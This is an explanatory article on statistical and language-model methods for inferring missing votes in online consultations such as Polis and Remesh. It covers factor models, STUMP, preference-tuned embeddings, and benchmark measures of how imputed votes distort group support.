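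With a separate utility in every cell, the model could fit the votes perfectly without predicting the missing ones. Bilich and colleagues prevent this by limiting the nuclear norm of *M*. Any table of utilities is a sum of layers, each made by multiplying a list of participants' numbers by a list of statements' numbers, as in the transport example. Each layer has a strength, called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of these strengths. Before any votes are included, the model treats all tables with a nuclear norm below a limit τ as equally plausible and rules out the rest.

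The transport example has one layer. Its strength is the length of the participants' list, √(2² + 2² + 2² + 0²) = 3.5, times the length of the statements' list, √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, or about 6.9. A second layer could give David a utility of 1 for all four statements and change nothing for the others. His chance of agreeing with each statement would then be 73%, which fits his votes much better. This layer has a strength of 2 and raises the total to 8.9. The model can include it in full if τ is 9, but if τ is 8 it has to weaken one of the two patterns. The limit therefore favours tables with a few strong patterns, called low-rank tables. The model is most likely to weaken or omit views that only a few people hold, because the same strength usually improves the fit more when used on a widely shared pattern.

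### What the 2019 experiment found

Bilich and colleagues presented the model at a workshop in 2019 and posted the paper online in 2023. They tested it in a live conversation with about 110 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about their experience of this work. The questions included what they liked to do in their free time and what Amazon could do better. For each question, the group had four minutes and gave an average of 136 answers, 1,537 agreement votes and 1,453 pair choices.

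The agreement votes filled about 10% of the matrix. The average statement received 11 votes, compared with six in the right-to-assemble dialogue, so the test was somewhat easier than some of Remesh's later work. Most of the questions were also far milder than those in the peace talks the researchers were designing the system for.

To see how much data the model needed, they split the votes 50 times, trained the model on between 5% and 95% of them, and tested it on held-out agreement votes. Accuracy rose steadily at first and levelled off at 70 to 80% when the model had about 15 votes per person, divided equally between agreement votes and pair choices. That ratio was close to the best, but changing it made little difference.

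The researchers also estimated the uncertainty in each agreement rate. They used the posterior, the set of utility tables that remain plausible given the votes, each weighted by how well it explains them. The software draws many tables from the posterior and, in each one, calculates every statement's agreement rate as the average of σ(*m*ᵢⱼ) over all participants. The spread of these rates is the uncertainty. At 15 votes per person, Bilich and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

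They compared two ways of drawing the tables. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an established method, took about 23 minutes, too long for a live dialogue. Stochastic weight averaging took about ten seconds. It finds a table that fits the votes well, keeps adjusting it in large steps, and treats the tables it passes through as the sample. At 15 votes per person, the two methods' standard deviations differed by about 0.2 points. But with fewer than two votes per person, the fast method substantially understated the uncertainty.

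### Why a narrow range can be wrong

A standard deviation of 1.5 points is remarkably small for so few votes. At 15 votes per person, the average statement received only about six agreement votes and appeared in a dozen pairs. Estimating an evenly split group's agreement rate that precisely by counting votes would require about 100 of the 110 participants to vote on the statement. Nearly all of the claimed precision therefore comes from the model's assumptions about how votes are related.

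Even if these assumptions were right, the range would be too narrow to predict a full count, because it describes the average probability and doesn't include random variation in the actual votes. Suppose 104 people have not voted on a statement, and each has exactly a 75% chance of agreeing. If they all voted independently, the agreement rate in the whole group would still vary with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

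A bigger problem is that the posterior assigns probability only to tables the model allows. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants think like David but have seen only statements about bikes. A one-factor model groups them with Ana and predicts that about two of them support the ring road. All 20 do, so the model underestimates support by nearly 18 points. Showing them ten more statements about bikes would narrow the range without correcting the error, because the model would assign a higher probability to their belonging with Ana.

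Biased exposure has the same effect. If nothing on record distinguishes riders from drivers, the posterior for the late-bus statement settles around 70% instead of 50%. The likelihood has no term for the chance that a person saw the statement, so the range does not widen to account for a skewed audience.

Bilich and colleagues checked the fast method's ranges against those of the slow method, but both use the same model, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake they share. A direct check would require asking nearly everyone to vote on some statements and seeing how often the actual rate fell inside the range. They list unrepresentative data, poor models and miscalibrated confidence among the risks, and recommend verifying models in use and showing a confidence estimate with every result. Collecting more votes may not solve the problem. When Lequeu and colleagues later gave newer models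 more votes per participant, predictions of individual votes improved, but the share of statements with plausible agreement rates hardly changed.

### New statements and new participants

All these methods fail when a statement has no votes or a participant has not cast any, a situation called the cold-start problem. A statement without votes has no average. Red Dwarf, an open-source library that reproduces Polis's analysis, used to have a function that filled gaps with averages. It stopped with an error if a statement had no votes, as the code change *Remove functions for old ported PCA code, and unused imputation* shows. The baseline model of Bilich and colleagues still returns a number, 50%, but with a standard deviation of 35 points.

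In a factor model, the numbers for a statement with no votes don't appear in the likelihood, so no vote affects them. They keep their random starting values or, if the model penalises large numbers, shrink to zero, which gives everyone a 50% chance of agreeing. The same happens to the numbers for a participant who hasn't voted. On Polis's map, that person would sit exactly at the centre.

The first vote on a new statement helps predict other votes only if the voter's number is not 0. Suppose someone in the transport example proposes a tram line. If Ana votes first and agrees, the model gives the statement a 1 and predicts that Clara will probably agree and Ben probably will not. If David votes first, his vote gives no information about the statement's number, because his own number is 0 and the product is 0 whatever the statement's number is. Even Ana's vote is weak evidence, since Ben might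 like trams too.

Remesh has this problem at every prompt, because all the statements are new. Votes on earlier prompts may help to place the participants, but not the new statements. On Polis, a newcomer can repeat an existing statement in slightly different words, and the new version starts with none of the old one's votes. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis Opinion Matrix* page, Polis groups participants without any language processing, so it cannot use the similar wording to fill in the missing votes.

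## Adding the text of the statements: language-model embeddings

An embedding gives a statement a position as soon as somebody writes it, so a model that uses embeddings can predict votes on a statement nobody has seen yet. The simplest method, called nearest neighbour, finds the statement closest in meaning among those a participant has already voted on, and copies that vote. If someone agreed with "Pay for more doctors in villages", it predicts that they will agree with "Rural clinics need funding". Lequeu and colleagues include this method in their comparison. It needs no training, but it bases each prediction on a single vote by that participant and doesn't use anyone else's votes.

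*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents STUMP, a model from Remesh's researchers that instead uses embeddings to improve a latent factor model. The researchers wanted it to apply what it learned from one group, question or language to another.

### How STUMP predicts a vote

A pretrained language model first turns the text of statement *j* into an embedding, *e*ⱼ, which typically contains several hundred numbers. A matrix *W*, called a projection, condenses the embedding into a short list with one number per factor. From there STUMP works like an ordinary factor model, with *u*ᵢ as the participant's list:

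*P*(*i* agrees with *j*) = σ(*u*ᵢ · *W*ᵀ*e*ⱼ).

The language model supplies the embeddings, while the software learns *W* and the participants' lists from the votes.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and the model had two factors. *W* would then contain six weights:

| Number in the embedding | Weight for factor 1 | Weight for factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
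| **Projected statement** | **0.8** | **1.2** |

If the participant's list is (1, −0.5), the score is 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is 0.55, the model gives this person a 55% chance of agreeing. The third number in the embedding has no effect because both its weights are 0. It might track how formal the sentence is, which did not help predict anyone's vote.

An ordinary factor model has to learn 0.8 and 1.2 from votes on this statement. STUMP learns the weights in *W* from votes on all the statements and can then apply them to a new one straight away. New participants still have to vote, because their lists come from their votes. Lequeu and colleagues tried starting each participant's list from the embeddings of the statements that person had voted on, but this did not improve the results.

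The projection *W* is quite large for a single small dialogue. Lequeu and colleagues used embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual language model, which have 768 numbers each. With two factors, *W* has 1,536 weights, whereas an ordinary factor model would need only 600 numbers for 300 statements. STUMP could therefore fit noise more easily than the model it replaces. With 5,000 statements, the ordinary model would need 10,000 numbers, while *W* would stay the same size. A platform can also train *W* on votes from many earlier dialogues, which is probably the main benefit for a company like Remesh.

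Short answers are a problem when training across dialogues, because "Yes, but only with a warning" has the same embedding whether the question is about vaccines or fireworks. STUMP also learns a projection specific to the context, presumably so that the same words can lead to different predictions under different questions. Lequeu and colleagues left this projection out of their version because only the Remesh data recorded the context.

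With a multilingual embedding model, votes on statements in one language can also help predict votes on statements in another. The model places a sentence and its translation close together, so a projection learned partly from French votes can be applied to a German statement, though it may not work equally well in both languages. Lequeu and colleagues broke down the results of Eurhope, the consultation in 22 languages, and found that the models worked better for some languages than for others.

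In 2023, Remesh's main model for predicting votes combined a language model with a latent factor model, according to an appendix by Konya, Schirch and colleagues. Remesh may well have changed it since.

If the embeddings stay fixed, votes on a statement can change its numbers only by changing *W*, which all the statements share. Two statements with the same embedding would get the same predictions even if everyone had voted for one and against the other. A designer could fix this by giving each statement a few extra numbers of its own, which start at 0 and change as votes come in. Predictions for a new statement would then depend mostly on its text, and gradually more on its votes as they accumulate.

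### Can the number of votes per person stay the same?

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* illustrates why Remesh's researchers care so much about needing fewer votes. If everyone on Earth wrote one statement and then voted every ten seconds, nonstop, for a year, they would fill about 0.04% of the resulting vote matrix.

Konya, Qiu and colleagues measure savings in votes by data efficiency, *NK*/*n*, where *N* is the number of participants, *K* the number of statements and *n* the number of votes. In the earlier example of 300 people casting 12 votes each, there were 25 cells for every vote. They report that under two protocols they designed for collecting votes, STUMP's data efficiency grows in proportion to *n*, so the number of votes needed per person stays constant as participants and statements increase.

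The growth itself is a matter of arithmetic. If everyone writes one statement and casts *c* votes, then *n* = *cN* and *K* = *N*, so

*NK*/*n* = *N*/*c* = *n*/*c*².

If each person casts 12 votes, data efficiency rises from 25 for 300 people to 417 for 5,000. Filling the gaps with random votes would give the same figures, so the value of the predictions depends on whether they remain as accurate when the matrix grows.

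There is some reason to expect this. The average statement still receives 12 votes as the group grows, so even a factor model that ignores the text would have as much information about each person and statement as before. Embeddings should make more difference when statements outnumber people. If 300 participants had 3,000 statements to vote on, perhaps because many were carried over from earlier dialogues, each statement would receive about one vote, and its wording would be the main clue to who supports it.

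It is less clear how many votes each person needs to cast. Lequeu and colleagues cite the 2022 study as finding no improvement in accuracy above five votes per participant. Their own tests did show improvement beyond five votes, but they measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on agreements and accuracy on disagreements. Improvement on the less common kind of vote can fail to show up in ordinary accuracy, since a model that always predicts agreement will be right 75% of the time if 75% of the votes are agreements.

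It also matters which five statements a person votes on. If David, in the transport example, voted only on statements about bikes, his votes would not show that he also wants a wider ring road, and adding an embedding cannot show this either.

### Similar words, opposite opinions

Embeddings mostly measure whether texts are about the same topic. Their developers train and test them on tasks such as finding documents that answer a query. It's fine for a search engine to treat arguments for and against a policy as similar, but this can make vote predictions badly wrong, because people who approve of one argument will probably reject the other.

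*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compares a text that reads "It should be legal" and adds that religion has "no place in politics" with two others. The first changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", which reverses the opinion but keeps almost all the wording. The second expresses the original opinion in different words, arguing that legislation should remain "secular, without religious influence". A standard embedding model, sentence-T5-XL, gave the reversed version a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than the reworded version (0.82).

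These scores are cosine similarities, which are 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because all the embeddings here have length 1, the cosine equals the sum of products used in the factor models.

Blair and colleagues describe the problem as a missing invariance. A measure of whether two people would endorse the same things should not change when someone rewrites a statement without changing its stance. Ordinary embeddings lack this property because they mix a component for stance and values with another for everything else, including wording, style and topic. Suppose a participant wrote text *a* and prefers statement *p* to statement *n*. The difference in cosine similarity, called the margin, splits into two terms:

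cos(*a*, *p*) − cos(*a*, *n*) = Δ_S + Δ_T.

The margin between the statements is Δ_S + Δ_T, where Δ_S comes from stance and Δ_T from the rest. The model ranks the statements correctly when the margin is above zero. In the example, the margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. Nobody knows the exact split, but stance might contribute +0.20 and wording −0.25. Halving the weight on wording would then raise the margin to 0.20 − 0.125 = 0.075 and put the statements in the right order.

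In real consultations, wording is often a useful clue to how people will vote, because people who share an opinion tend to use the same phrases. Blair and colleagues took Remesh and Polis votes and sorted the statements by their similarity to what each voter had written. With all four embedding models they tested, voters approved the most similar fifth of statements at a rate 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the least similar fifth. This difference could have come from the wording, the stance or both.

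To separate stance from wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite participants' real texts in two ways. One rewrite reversed the stance but kept the wording, and the other changed the wording but kept the stance. This gave them 875 "hard triplets", each an original and its two rewrites. They also built ordinary triplets from real votes, each with a participant's own text, a statement the participant liked more and one they liked less. Random guessing would get half of the triplets right in both sets.

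The original models did somewhat better than guessing on real votes. On hard triplets, three of the four did far worse:

| Embedding model | Real votes, original | Real votes, tuned | Hard triplets, original | Hard triplets, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

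(The tuned models went through the extra training described below.)

The evidence doesn't quite establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the original models succeed on real votes almost entirely because of wording and other features that happen to accompany preferences. GPT-4o made the differences in wording as large as it could, and real statements rarely differ so neatly. The hard triplets do show that wording can overwhelm stance when the two conflict, and a platform may well collect statements like that. For example, if one participant copied another's proposal and inserted "not", the embedding could lead the platform to infer that the original's supporters also approve of its opposite.

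Newer models did not solve the problem. Blair and colleagues compared 25 existing models on the real votes, and sentence-T5-XL was the best of them. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9%, and Voyage-4-large, which Voyage AI released in January 2026, scored 60.5%. A model designed to separate opposing stances scored 58.5%. When the researchers instructed another model, which accepts instructions, to find statements with the same stance and values, it scored 53.8%, the same as with its usual instruction for web searches.

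### Training an embedding to put less weight on wording

Wording and stance rarely conflict in real data, so Blair and colleagues created training data in which the two always conflict. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, spread across the range of views. GPT-4o then rewrote opinions from this pool into hard triplets. None of the training data came from the consultations used for testing.

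During training, the software adjusts the embedding model to reduce the loss

log(1 + e^(−margin)),

which is small when the preferred statement is clearly more similar to the original. In the example above, halving the weight on wording would reduce the loss from 0.72 to 0.66. The researchers prove that this is no accident. If the wording favours the wrong statement on average, whatever the stances are, then any weight on wording from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower expected loss than the weight of 1 in ordinary cosine similarity. The proof uses the fact that the loss is convex in this weight. Its slope is already positive when the weight is 0, so the loss keeps rising all the way to 1.

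The theorem applies to hard triplets and does not show that the change will help with real votes. Too much training could do harm, because the model would eventually give wording a negative weight and treat a statement as more agreeable because it is phrased differently. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets.

The tuned version of sentence-T5-XL put the statements about religion in the right order, but only narrowly (0.81 against 0.79). Its accuracy on the hard triplets rose by almost 32 points, to 80%. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test triplets, so some of this gain could have come from patterns in how it rewrites text, but accuracy was just as high when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training triplets. When wording and stance agreed in the training triplets instead of conflicting, accuracy on the hard triplets reached only 59%.

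On real votes, accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, to 68.6%, averaged over 11 datasets that differ greatly in size and type. Three are surveys about abortion and chatbots in which people rated statements written by AI, three are Remesh dialogues, and five are Polis conversations. Four of the Polis datasets have fewer than 20 usable participants, because a person had to have both voted and written a comment to be included.

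The gain was also uneven. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.9% on the chatbot survey, from 69.2% to 61.9% on a New Zealand conversation about basic income, and very slightly on the right-to-assemble dialogue. However, the basic-income test had only five participants, and the average accuracy per participant rose in every dataset, including this one. Across all 442 test participants, tuning improved the predictions for 52% and worsened them for 31%.

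GPT-4o then classified 913 of the remaining errors. It attributed 61% to similar wording, so the tuning had not removed the original problem. It attributed another 20% to participants writing too little to reveal their preferences. That category made up 73% of the errors on Bowling Green's short Polis comments but only 6% on the surveys, where people wrote more. Better embeddings won't help when a participant's only comment is "fix the roads", but the platform could ask for another sentence.

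### Learning what matters from votes on the topic

Even a well-tuned general model doesn't capture which differences matter in a particular consultation, but votes can show this. The main difference might be between religious and secular arguments in a debate about abortion, or between people who care most about free speech and those who care most about safety in a debate about campus protests.

Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and trained a projection, *L*, on the votes in each dataset. *L* condenses the embeddings of both the participant's text and the statement to 20 numbers. The closer the two are, the more the model expects the participant to like the statement:

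*U* = −‖*L*ᵀ*a* − *L*ᵀ*x*‖²,

where *a* and *x* are the two embeddings and the double bars mean length. If a participant's text lands at (1, 0), a statement at (0.8, 0.1) has a *U* of −0.05 and one at (−0.9, 0.2) has −3.65. The difference is 3.6, and σ(3.6) is 0.97, so the model gives a 97% chance that the participant prefers the closer statement.

This method got 77.6% of the triplets from real votes right, compared with 68.6% for the tuned embedding. It also got 81.1% of the hard triplets right without training on any. In the example about religion, the shared opinion scored 0.99 and the opposite one −0.74. The original embedding must therefore have contained the information about stance, but cosine similarity gave too much weight to everything else.

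The projection's simplicity seems to have helped. When Blair and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network, accuracy fell to 73.5% on real votes and 66.5% on hard triplets. Using more factors improved the results only up to about 20.

The projection needs few votes. About 50 triplets from a topic were enough to beat the tuned embedding, and the benefit levelled off by about 1,000. A participant who agrees with five statements and disagrees with five others provides 25 triplets, because each liked statement can be paired with each disliked one. Forty such participants would provide 1,000, although triplets that reuse the same votes are less informative than triplets built from separate votes.

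The 9-point advantage may overstate how well the projection would do on new statements. The researchers split the training and test data by participant, so the projection could learn from other people's votes on the same statements. In the surveys, which had only five to ten statements each, it could partly learn which statements were generally popular. In the Remesh dialogues, which had between 764 and 1,274 statements each, the advantage over the tuned embedding was about 9 points on campus protests, 5 on the right to assemble and 1 on foreign intervention.

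The results support the basic design of STUMP, which also learns a projection of embeddings from votes. But STUMP places participants by how they voted, while Blair and colleagues place them by what they wrote, so their method can make predictions for someone who has written an answer but not yet voted. STUMP also multiplies the two lists, whereas Blair and colleagues measure the distance between them. When they tried multiplication instead, it did equally well on real votes (77.9%) but worse on hard triplets (73.3%). They suggest that the distance formula captures something about a statement's general quality that multiplication misses.

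A platform could combine the two improvements. Training the projection on top of the tuned embedding left accuracy on real votes almost unchanged, at 78.0%, but raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4%. The tuned embedding would be useful in the first minute of a dialogue, before there are enough votes to train a projection. Lequeu and colleagues tested the tuned embedding alongside LaBSE when comparing ways to predict missing votes.

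Ranking statements is still easier than filling in a vote matrix because, as with pair choices, a preference does not show whether the person accepts either statement. Estimating an agreement rate also requires knowing how close a statement has to be before the participant says yes. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the distances are calibrated for this. In the surveys, however, similarity tracked people's seven-point ratings better after either tuning or projection. On one abortion survey, the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in order, rose from 0.42 to 0.54 with tuning and 0.72 with projection.

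Small gains in ranking may also mean small gains in finding groups. Blair and colleagues grouped Remesh participants by embedding their comments, then measured how much more often people agreed with statements from their own group than with other people's. The difference was 5.6 points with the original embedding, 6.7 with the tuned embedding and 6.6 with the projection, though the projection's improvement could not be distinguished from chance.

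### Asking a language model to predict the vote

An embedding model processes each text separately, before the software compares it with anything. If the embedding leaves out the difference between "legal" and "illegal", a later step can't recover it. A chat model can take a participant's views and the new statement in the same prompt and compare them directly.

Adding the text of the statements should help when a prediction requires reasoning as well as similarity. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* gives the example of someone who agrees that "Dogs are man's best friend" and that people's friends should not be harmed. We could reasonably infer that this person thinks dogs should not be harmed. The two statements are about different subjects, and the inference requires combining them.

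The prompt can contain past votes, a written opinion or both. Generative social choice uses language models to write statements that represent a group and to predict, from people's written answers, how much they would like each statement. Lequeu and colleagues instead gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the statements a participant had supported and opposed, and asked it to answer 1 if the person would approve a new statement and 0 otherwise. They took the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability.

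They ran this on only three of their 14 consultations because it requires so much computation. Eurhope alone would have required about 250 million predictions. The single Remesh prompt in the earlier example would require 86,400, and the moderator wants the results within seconds. Asking for many predictions in one request would save time, as would using the model only for statements with very few votes. Qwen3-8B is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so its performance is a poor guide to what prompting can achieve.

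A more basic limitation is that a prompt containing one person's votes leaves out the rest of the group's votes. A factor model learns from the consultation that people who want bike lanes also want a car-free centre. A prompted model has to rely on associations from its training data, which may work well for national politics but poorly for a dispute over one town's ring road, where people may not divide into the usual camps. David's votes would again be hard to predict, because the training data probably includes many texts in which cyclists oppose new roads.

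Adding age, gender or party to the prompt could make this worse by leading the model to predict a group's stereotype. Suppose 100 participants belong to the same party, 70 of them would support a statement, and the model has no other information about them. If it correctly estimates a 70% chance of support for each person and then takes the more probable answer, it counts all 100 as supporters, including the 30 who disagree. Counting positive utilities had a similar effect in the one-utility model, where it turned 73% support into 99%.

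Keeping the probabilities would give the right total of 70, but each person would still have the same 70%. If most of the dissenters were young, a breakdown by age would not show it. The model could identify the dissenters only by their other votes or by what they had written.

A platform can test for this by running the same votes and text through the model twice, changing only the demographic label, and counting how many predictions change. It can also measure accuracy separately for people who voted against the majority of their own group. Leaving out the labels would not remove the risk entirely, because the model may still infer the group from a participant's votes and vocabulary.

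## How accurate inferred votes are, and what accuracy leaves out

The usual way to test a model that fills in votes is to hide some real votes, have the model predict them, and count how many it gets right. In Remesh's 2019 experiment, the model predicted 70 to 80% of the hidden votes correctly. But organisers of a consultation want to know how much support each statement has and which groups that support comes from, and a model can predict most individual votes correctly while getting these totals badly wrong.

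Lequeu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that correctly predicts 75% of the held-out votes but lowers support for one statement from 80% to 40%. The model must have misclassified at least half of that statement's supporters as opponents, but its better predictions on other statements keep its overall accuracy at 75%.

Errors leave a statement's total unchanged only if false agreements and false disagreements are equally common. Suppose a model fills in a whole column of the vote matrix. If the true support is *p*, and the model is right about a share *a* of the agreements and a share *d* of the disagreements, the predicted support is

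*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

Balanced accuracy is the average of *a* and *d*. In the table, both models have a balanced accuracy of 80%:

| True support | Model right on 80% of agreements and 80% of disagreements | Model right on 95% of agreements and 65% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 10% | 26% | 41% |

The model with equal error rates makes every statement look more contested than it is. The other model estimates support for the popular statement almost correctly, but its estimate for the unpopular one is four times the real figure. Both models have the same balanced accuracy, so an organiser who knew only that score could not tell them apart.

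### Comparing models on 14 consultations

To measure such distortions, Lequeu and colleagues used seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org. For each consultation, they randomly assigned 70% of the votes to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. They tried many settings for each model, trained it for up to 400 passes through the data, and kept the version with the highest balanced accuracy on the validation votes. They then kept the real votes and filled every gap in the matrix with the model's prediction.

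The comparison includes the nearest-neighbour method, an ordinary factor model and STUMP. Lequeu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B only on the three consultations that recorded participants' demographics: the Remesh dialogues on campus protests and on the right to assemble, and the German tax debate.

They also tested two forms of collaborative filtering. The usual one compares people, and the other looks for statements that received similar votes from the same people. If people who like bike lanes usually like the car-free centre too, a vote on one helps to predict a vote on the other. Neither form needs training.

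The most elaborate model, SBGCL, is a neural network that treats the consultation as a graph in which participants and statements are points, and each vote is a positive or negative link from a participant to a statement. The network also uses indirect links between participants and between statements. During training, it makes altered copies of the graph and learns descriptions of the points that stay similar across the copies, which should make it less dependent on any particular vote.

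### How the benchmark measures distortion

Besides balanced accuracy, Lequeu and colleagues use four main measures.

The *approval rate hit ratio* is the share of statements whose agreement rate is still plausible after the model has filled in the gaps. With *K* statements, it is

(1/*K*) × Σⱼ **1**[*r̂*ⱼ is in *I*ⱼ],

where *r̂*ⱼ is the agreement rate of statement *j* in the completed matrix, *I*ⱼ is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the real votes, and **1** counts 1 for each hit and 0 for each miss. They use the Wilson interval, which works better than the standard formula with few votes. If 4 of 6 voters agree, it runs from 30% to 90%. If 70% of 204 voters agree, it runs from 63% to 76%.

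*Consensus distortion* measures errors in group support. For each statement, it takes the group whose agreement rate the model got most wrong:

max over groups *c* of |*r̂*_cj − *r*_cj|,

where *r̂*_cj is group *c*'s predicted agreement with statement *j* and *r*_cj is its real agreement. The final score is the average over statements. In the late-bus example, filling the gaps with averages changed riders' support from 90% to 76% and drivers' support from 10% to 64%. The errors are 14 and 54 points, so the distortion is 54. Taking the worst group makes sense if the organisers are looking for consensus, because a single group that secretly objects is enough to spoil it.

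*Community stability* measures whether people who voted alike still belong together after the gaps are filled. Lequeu and colleagues take everyone with at least ten votes, sort them into clusters, then sort them again into the same number of clusters using the completed matrix. They compare the results with the adjusted Rand index,

(*A* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*).

Here *A* is the number of pairs of people who share a cluster in both sortings, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the number who share a cluster in a single sorting, averaged over the two. Identical clusters score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. If 13 people from each of two 50-person camps switched sides, the score would be 0.22.

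The *equalized odds ratio* compares error rates between demographic groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of agreements the model gets right, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of disagreements it mistakes for agreements. The ratio is

min(lowest TPR / highest TPR, lowest FPR / highest FPR).

Suppose the model correctly predicts 90% of younger people's agreements and 81% of older people's, but wrongly predicts agreement for 20% of younger people's disagreements and 40% of older people's. The two ratios are 0.9 (81/90) and 0.5 (20/40), and the score is the smaller one, 0.5. A score of 1 means the error rates are equal in every group.

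A model can have equal error rates across groups and still hide the disagreement between them. Lequeu and colleagues describe one group that supports statement 1 and opposes statement 2, and another that does the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups has the same error rate for each group, but its predictions show no disagreement, and the consensus distortion would be 50 points.

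### What the models got wrong

SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy, but ranked fifth on hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. Across all combinations of model and consultation, balanced accuracy explained 5% of the variation (R²) in hit ratio, 14% in community stability and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. Balanced accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing the model that distorts opinion least.

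No model had a hit ratio above 0.95 on any consultation. The ordinary factor model had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 points, which could make a group's 60% support look like 38% or 82%. Collaborative filtering had the highest average community stability, at 22.9 out of 100, and good balanced accuracy, but did worst on nearly all the other measures. The nearest-neighbour method did well on hit ratio and consensus distortion, but was less accurate and had the lowest community stability.

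Lequeu and colleagues judge STUMP the best compromise because it was only slightly less accurate than SBGCL and distorted opinion much less. This supports Remesh's choice to combine embeddings with latent factors, although even STUMP fell short of what the researchers consider acceptable for democratic use.

Lequeu and colleagues also tested whether more votes would help by giving the models 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all of each person's training votes in the three consultations with demographic data. With more votes, balanced accuracy improved, both overall and in the worst-served group, and consensus distortion fell. But the hit ratio, equalized odds ratio and community stability hardly changed. They conclude that several of the models' problems are structural and do not come from a shortage of votes.

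### How much of the distortion is noise?

The benchmark probably exaggerates some of these problems, because consensus distortion compares predictions with held-out votes, and the Remesh dialogues have very few of those. A 15% test set has about 1,130 votes for 1,296 statements in the right-to-assemble dialogue, and about 910 for 1,020 in campus-protests. The average statement therefore has less than one test vote, and even fewer within each age or political group.

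If a group has only one test vote on a statement, its measured support is either 0% or 100%. The distortion is 0 when the model predicts that vote correctly and 100 points when it doesn't. A model that is right 80% of the time would therefore have an average distortion of 20 points in that group, close to the best score of 21.7, even if it didn't tend to overestimate or underestimate anyone's support.

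Lequeu and colleagues count only eligible statements, so they may exclude cases like this. But a rule strict enough to remove most of the noise would exclude nearly all the Remesh statements, and the measure would then depend mainly on the 25 statements in the German tax debate.

Those 25 have about 97 test votes each, which is better but still few for comparing groups. Suppose four groups each cast 25 of these votes, and the model gets 20% wrong, with false agreements and false disagreements equally likely. Chance alone would give each group's rate a typical error of about 9 points. Because the measure uses the group with the largest error, the average distortion would be about 13 points. Analysts could estimate this noise by simulating votes from the model's own probabilities and recalculating the distortion. Only distortion well above the simulated level would be evidence that the model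 misjudges groups.

Even a model that filled in every vote correctly would have a hit ratio of around 0.95 on a sparse consultation, and sometimes a little less, because a 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20. A score of 0.93 would therefore be no cause for concern, though 0.5 would be. The test is also much easier to pass on Remesh than on Polis or Make.org, because six votes give an interval about 60 percentage points wide.

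This difference also makes the R² figures weaker evidence. The regressions pool all the consultations, so differences between consultations could hide a link between accuracy and distortion within each one. SBGCL's rankings are better evidence because they compare models on the same data, and they show at least that the most accurate model is not the most faithful one.

It is also unclear how high community stability could be. The original clusters come from a sparse matrix, and some may reflect which statements people happened to see. If so, even a perfect model might correctly move many people to other clusters. The stability of the original clusters could be roughly estimated by randomly splitting each person's real votes into two halves, clustering people on each half, and comparing the results.

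On the other hand, biased exposure could make the models look better than they are, as in the late-bus example. Other choices in the benchmark put Remesh at a disadvantage. The benchmark's version of STUMP lacks the projection that adapts it to each question, and it learns nothing from pair choices, which made up about half of the votes in the experiment by Bilich and colleagues. The benchmark also appears to train STUMP on each consultation separately, although Konya, Qiu and colleagues designed it to learn across dialogues. Remesh's own model might do better, which Remesh could check by running the same tests on it and publishing the results.

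### Probabilities, or yes and no

Some of the distortion may come from how the platform turns predictions into an agreement rate. It can average people's probabilities of agreeing, or it can round each one to a yes or a no. In the one-utility model, rounding turned 73% support into 99%.

Rounding can even reverse a majority:

| Predicted chances among 100 people | Averaging | Counting those above 50% |
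|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 60 people at 55%, 40 at 5% | 35% | 60% |
| 40 people at 95%, 60 at 45% | 65% | 40% |

In the second row, most people lean very slightly towards agreement, while the rest are almost certain to disagree. Rounding discards that difference in strength. Rounding does little harm when nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but opinions in a consultation are often harder to predict.

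Rounding each person's probability of agreeing to "agree" or "disagree" is the best way to guess individual votes. If everyone has a 60% chance of agreeing, predicting "agree" for all of them will be right 60% of the time. Randomly assigning agreement to 60% of them would produce the correct total, but only 52% of the individual guesses would be right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Judging methods by their accuracy on individual votes therefore favours rounding, even though it would put total agreement at 100% instead of 60%.

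Balanced accuracy can make this worse. If 75% of all votes are agreements, each disagreement counts three times as much as an agreement in the score. A model then scores best by predicting agreement only for people whose chance of agreeing is above 75%. A statement that everyone has a 70% chance of supporting would get no predicted support. Lequeu and colleagues used balanced accuracy to choose between versions of each model, so some of the chosen versions may underpredict support in this way.

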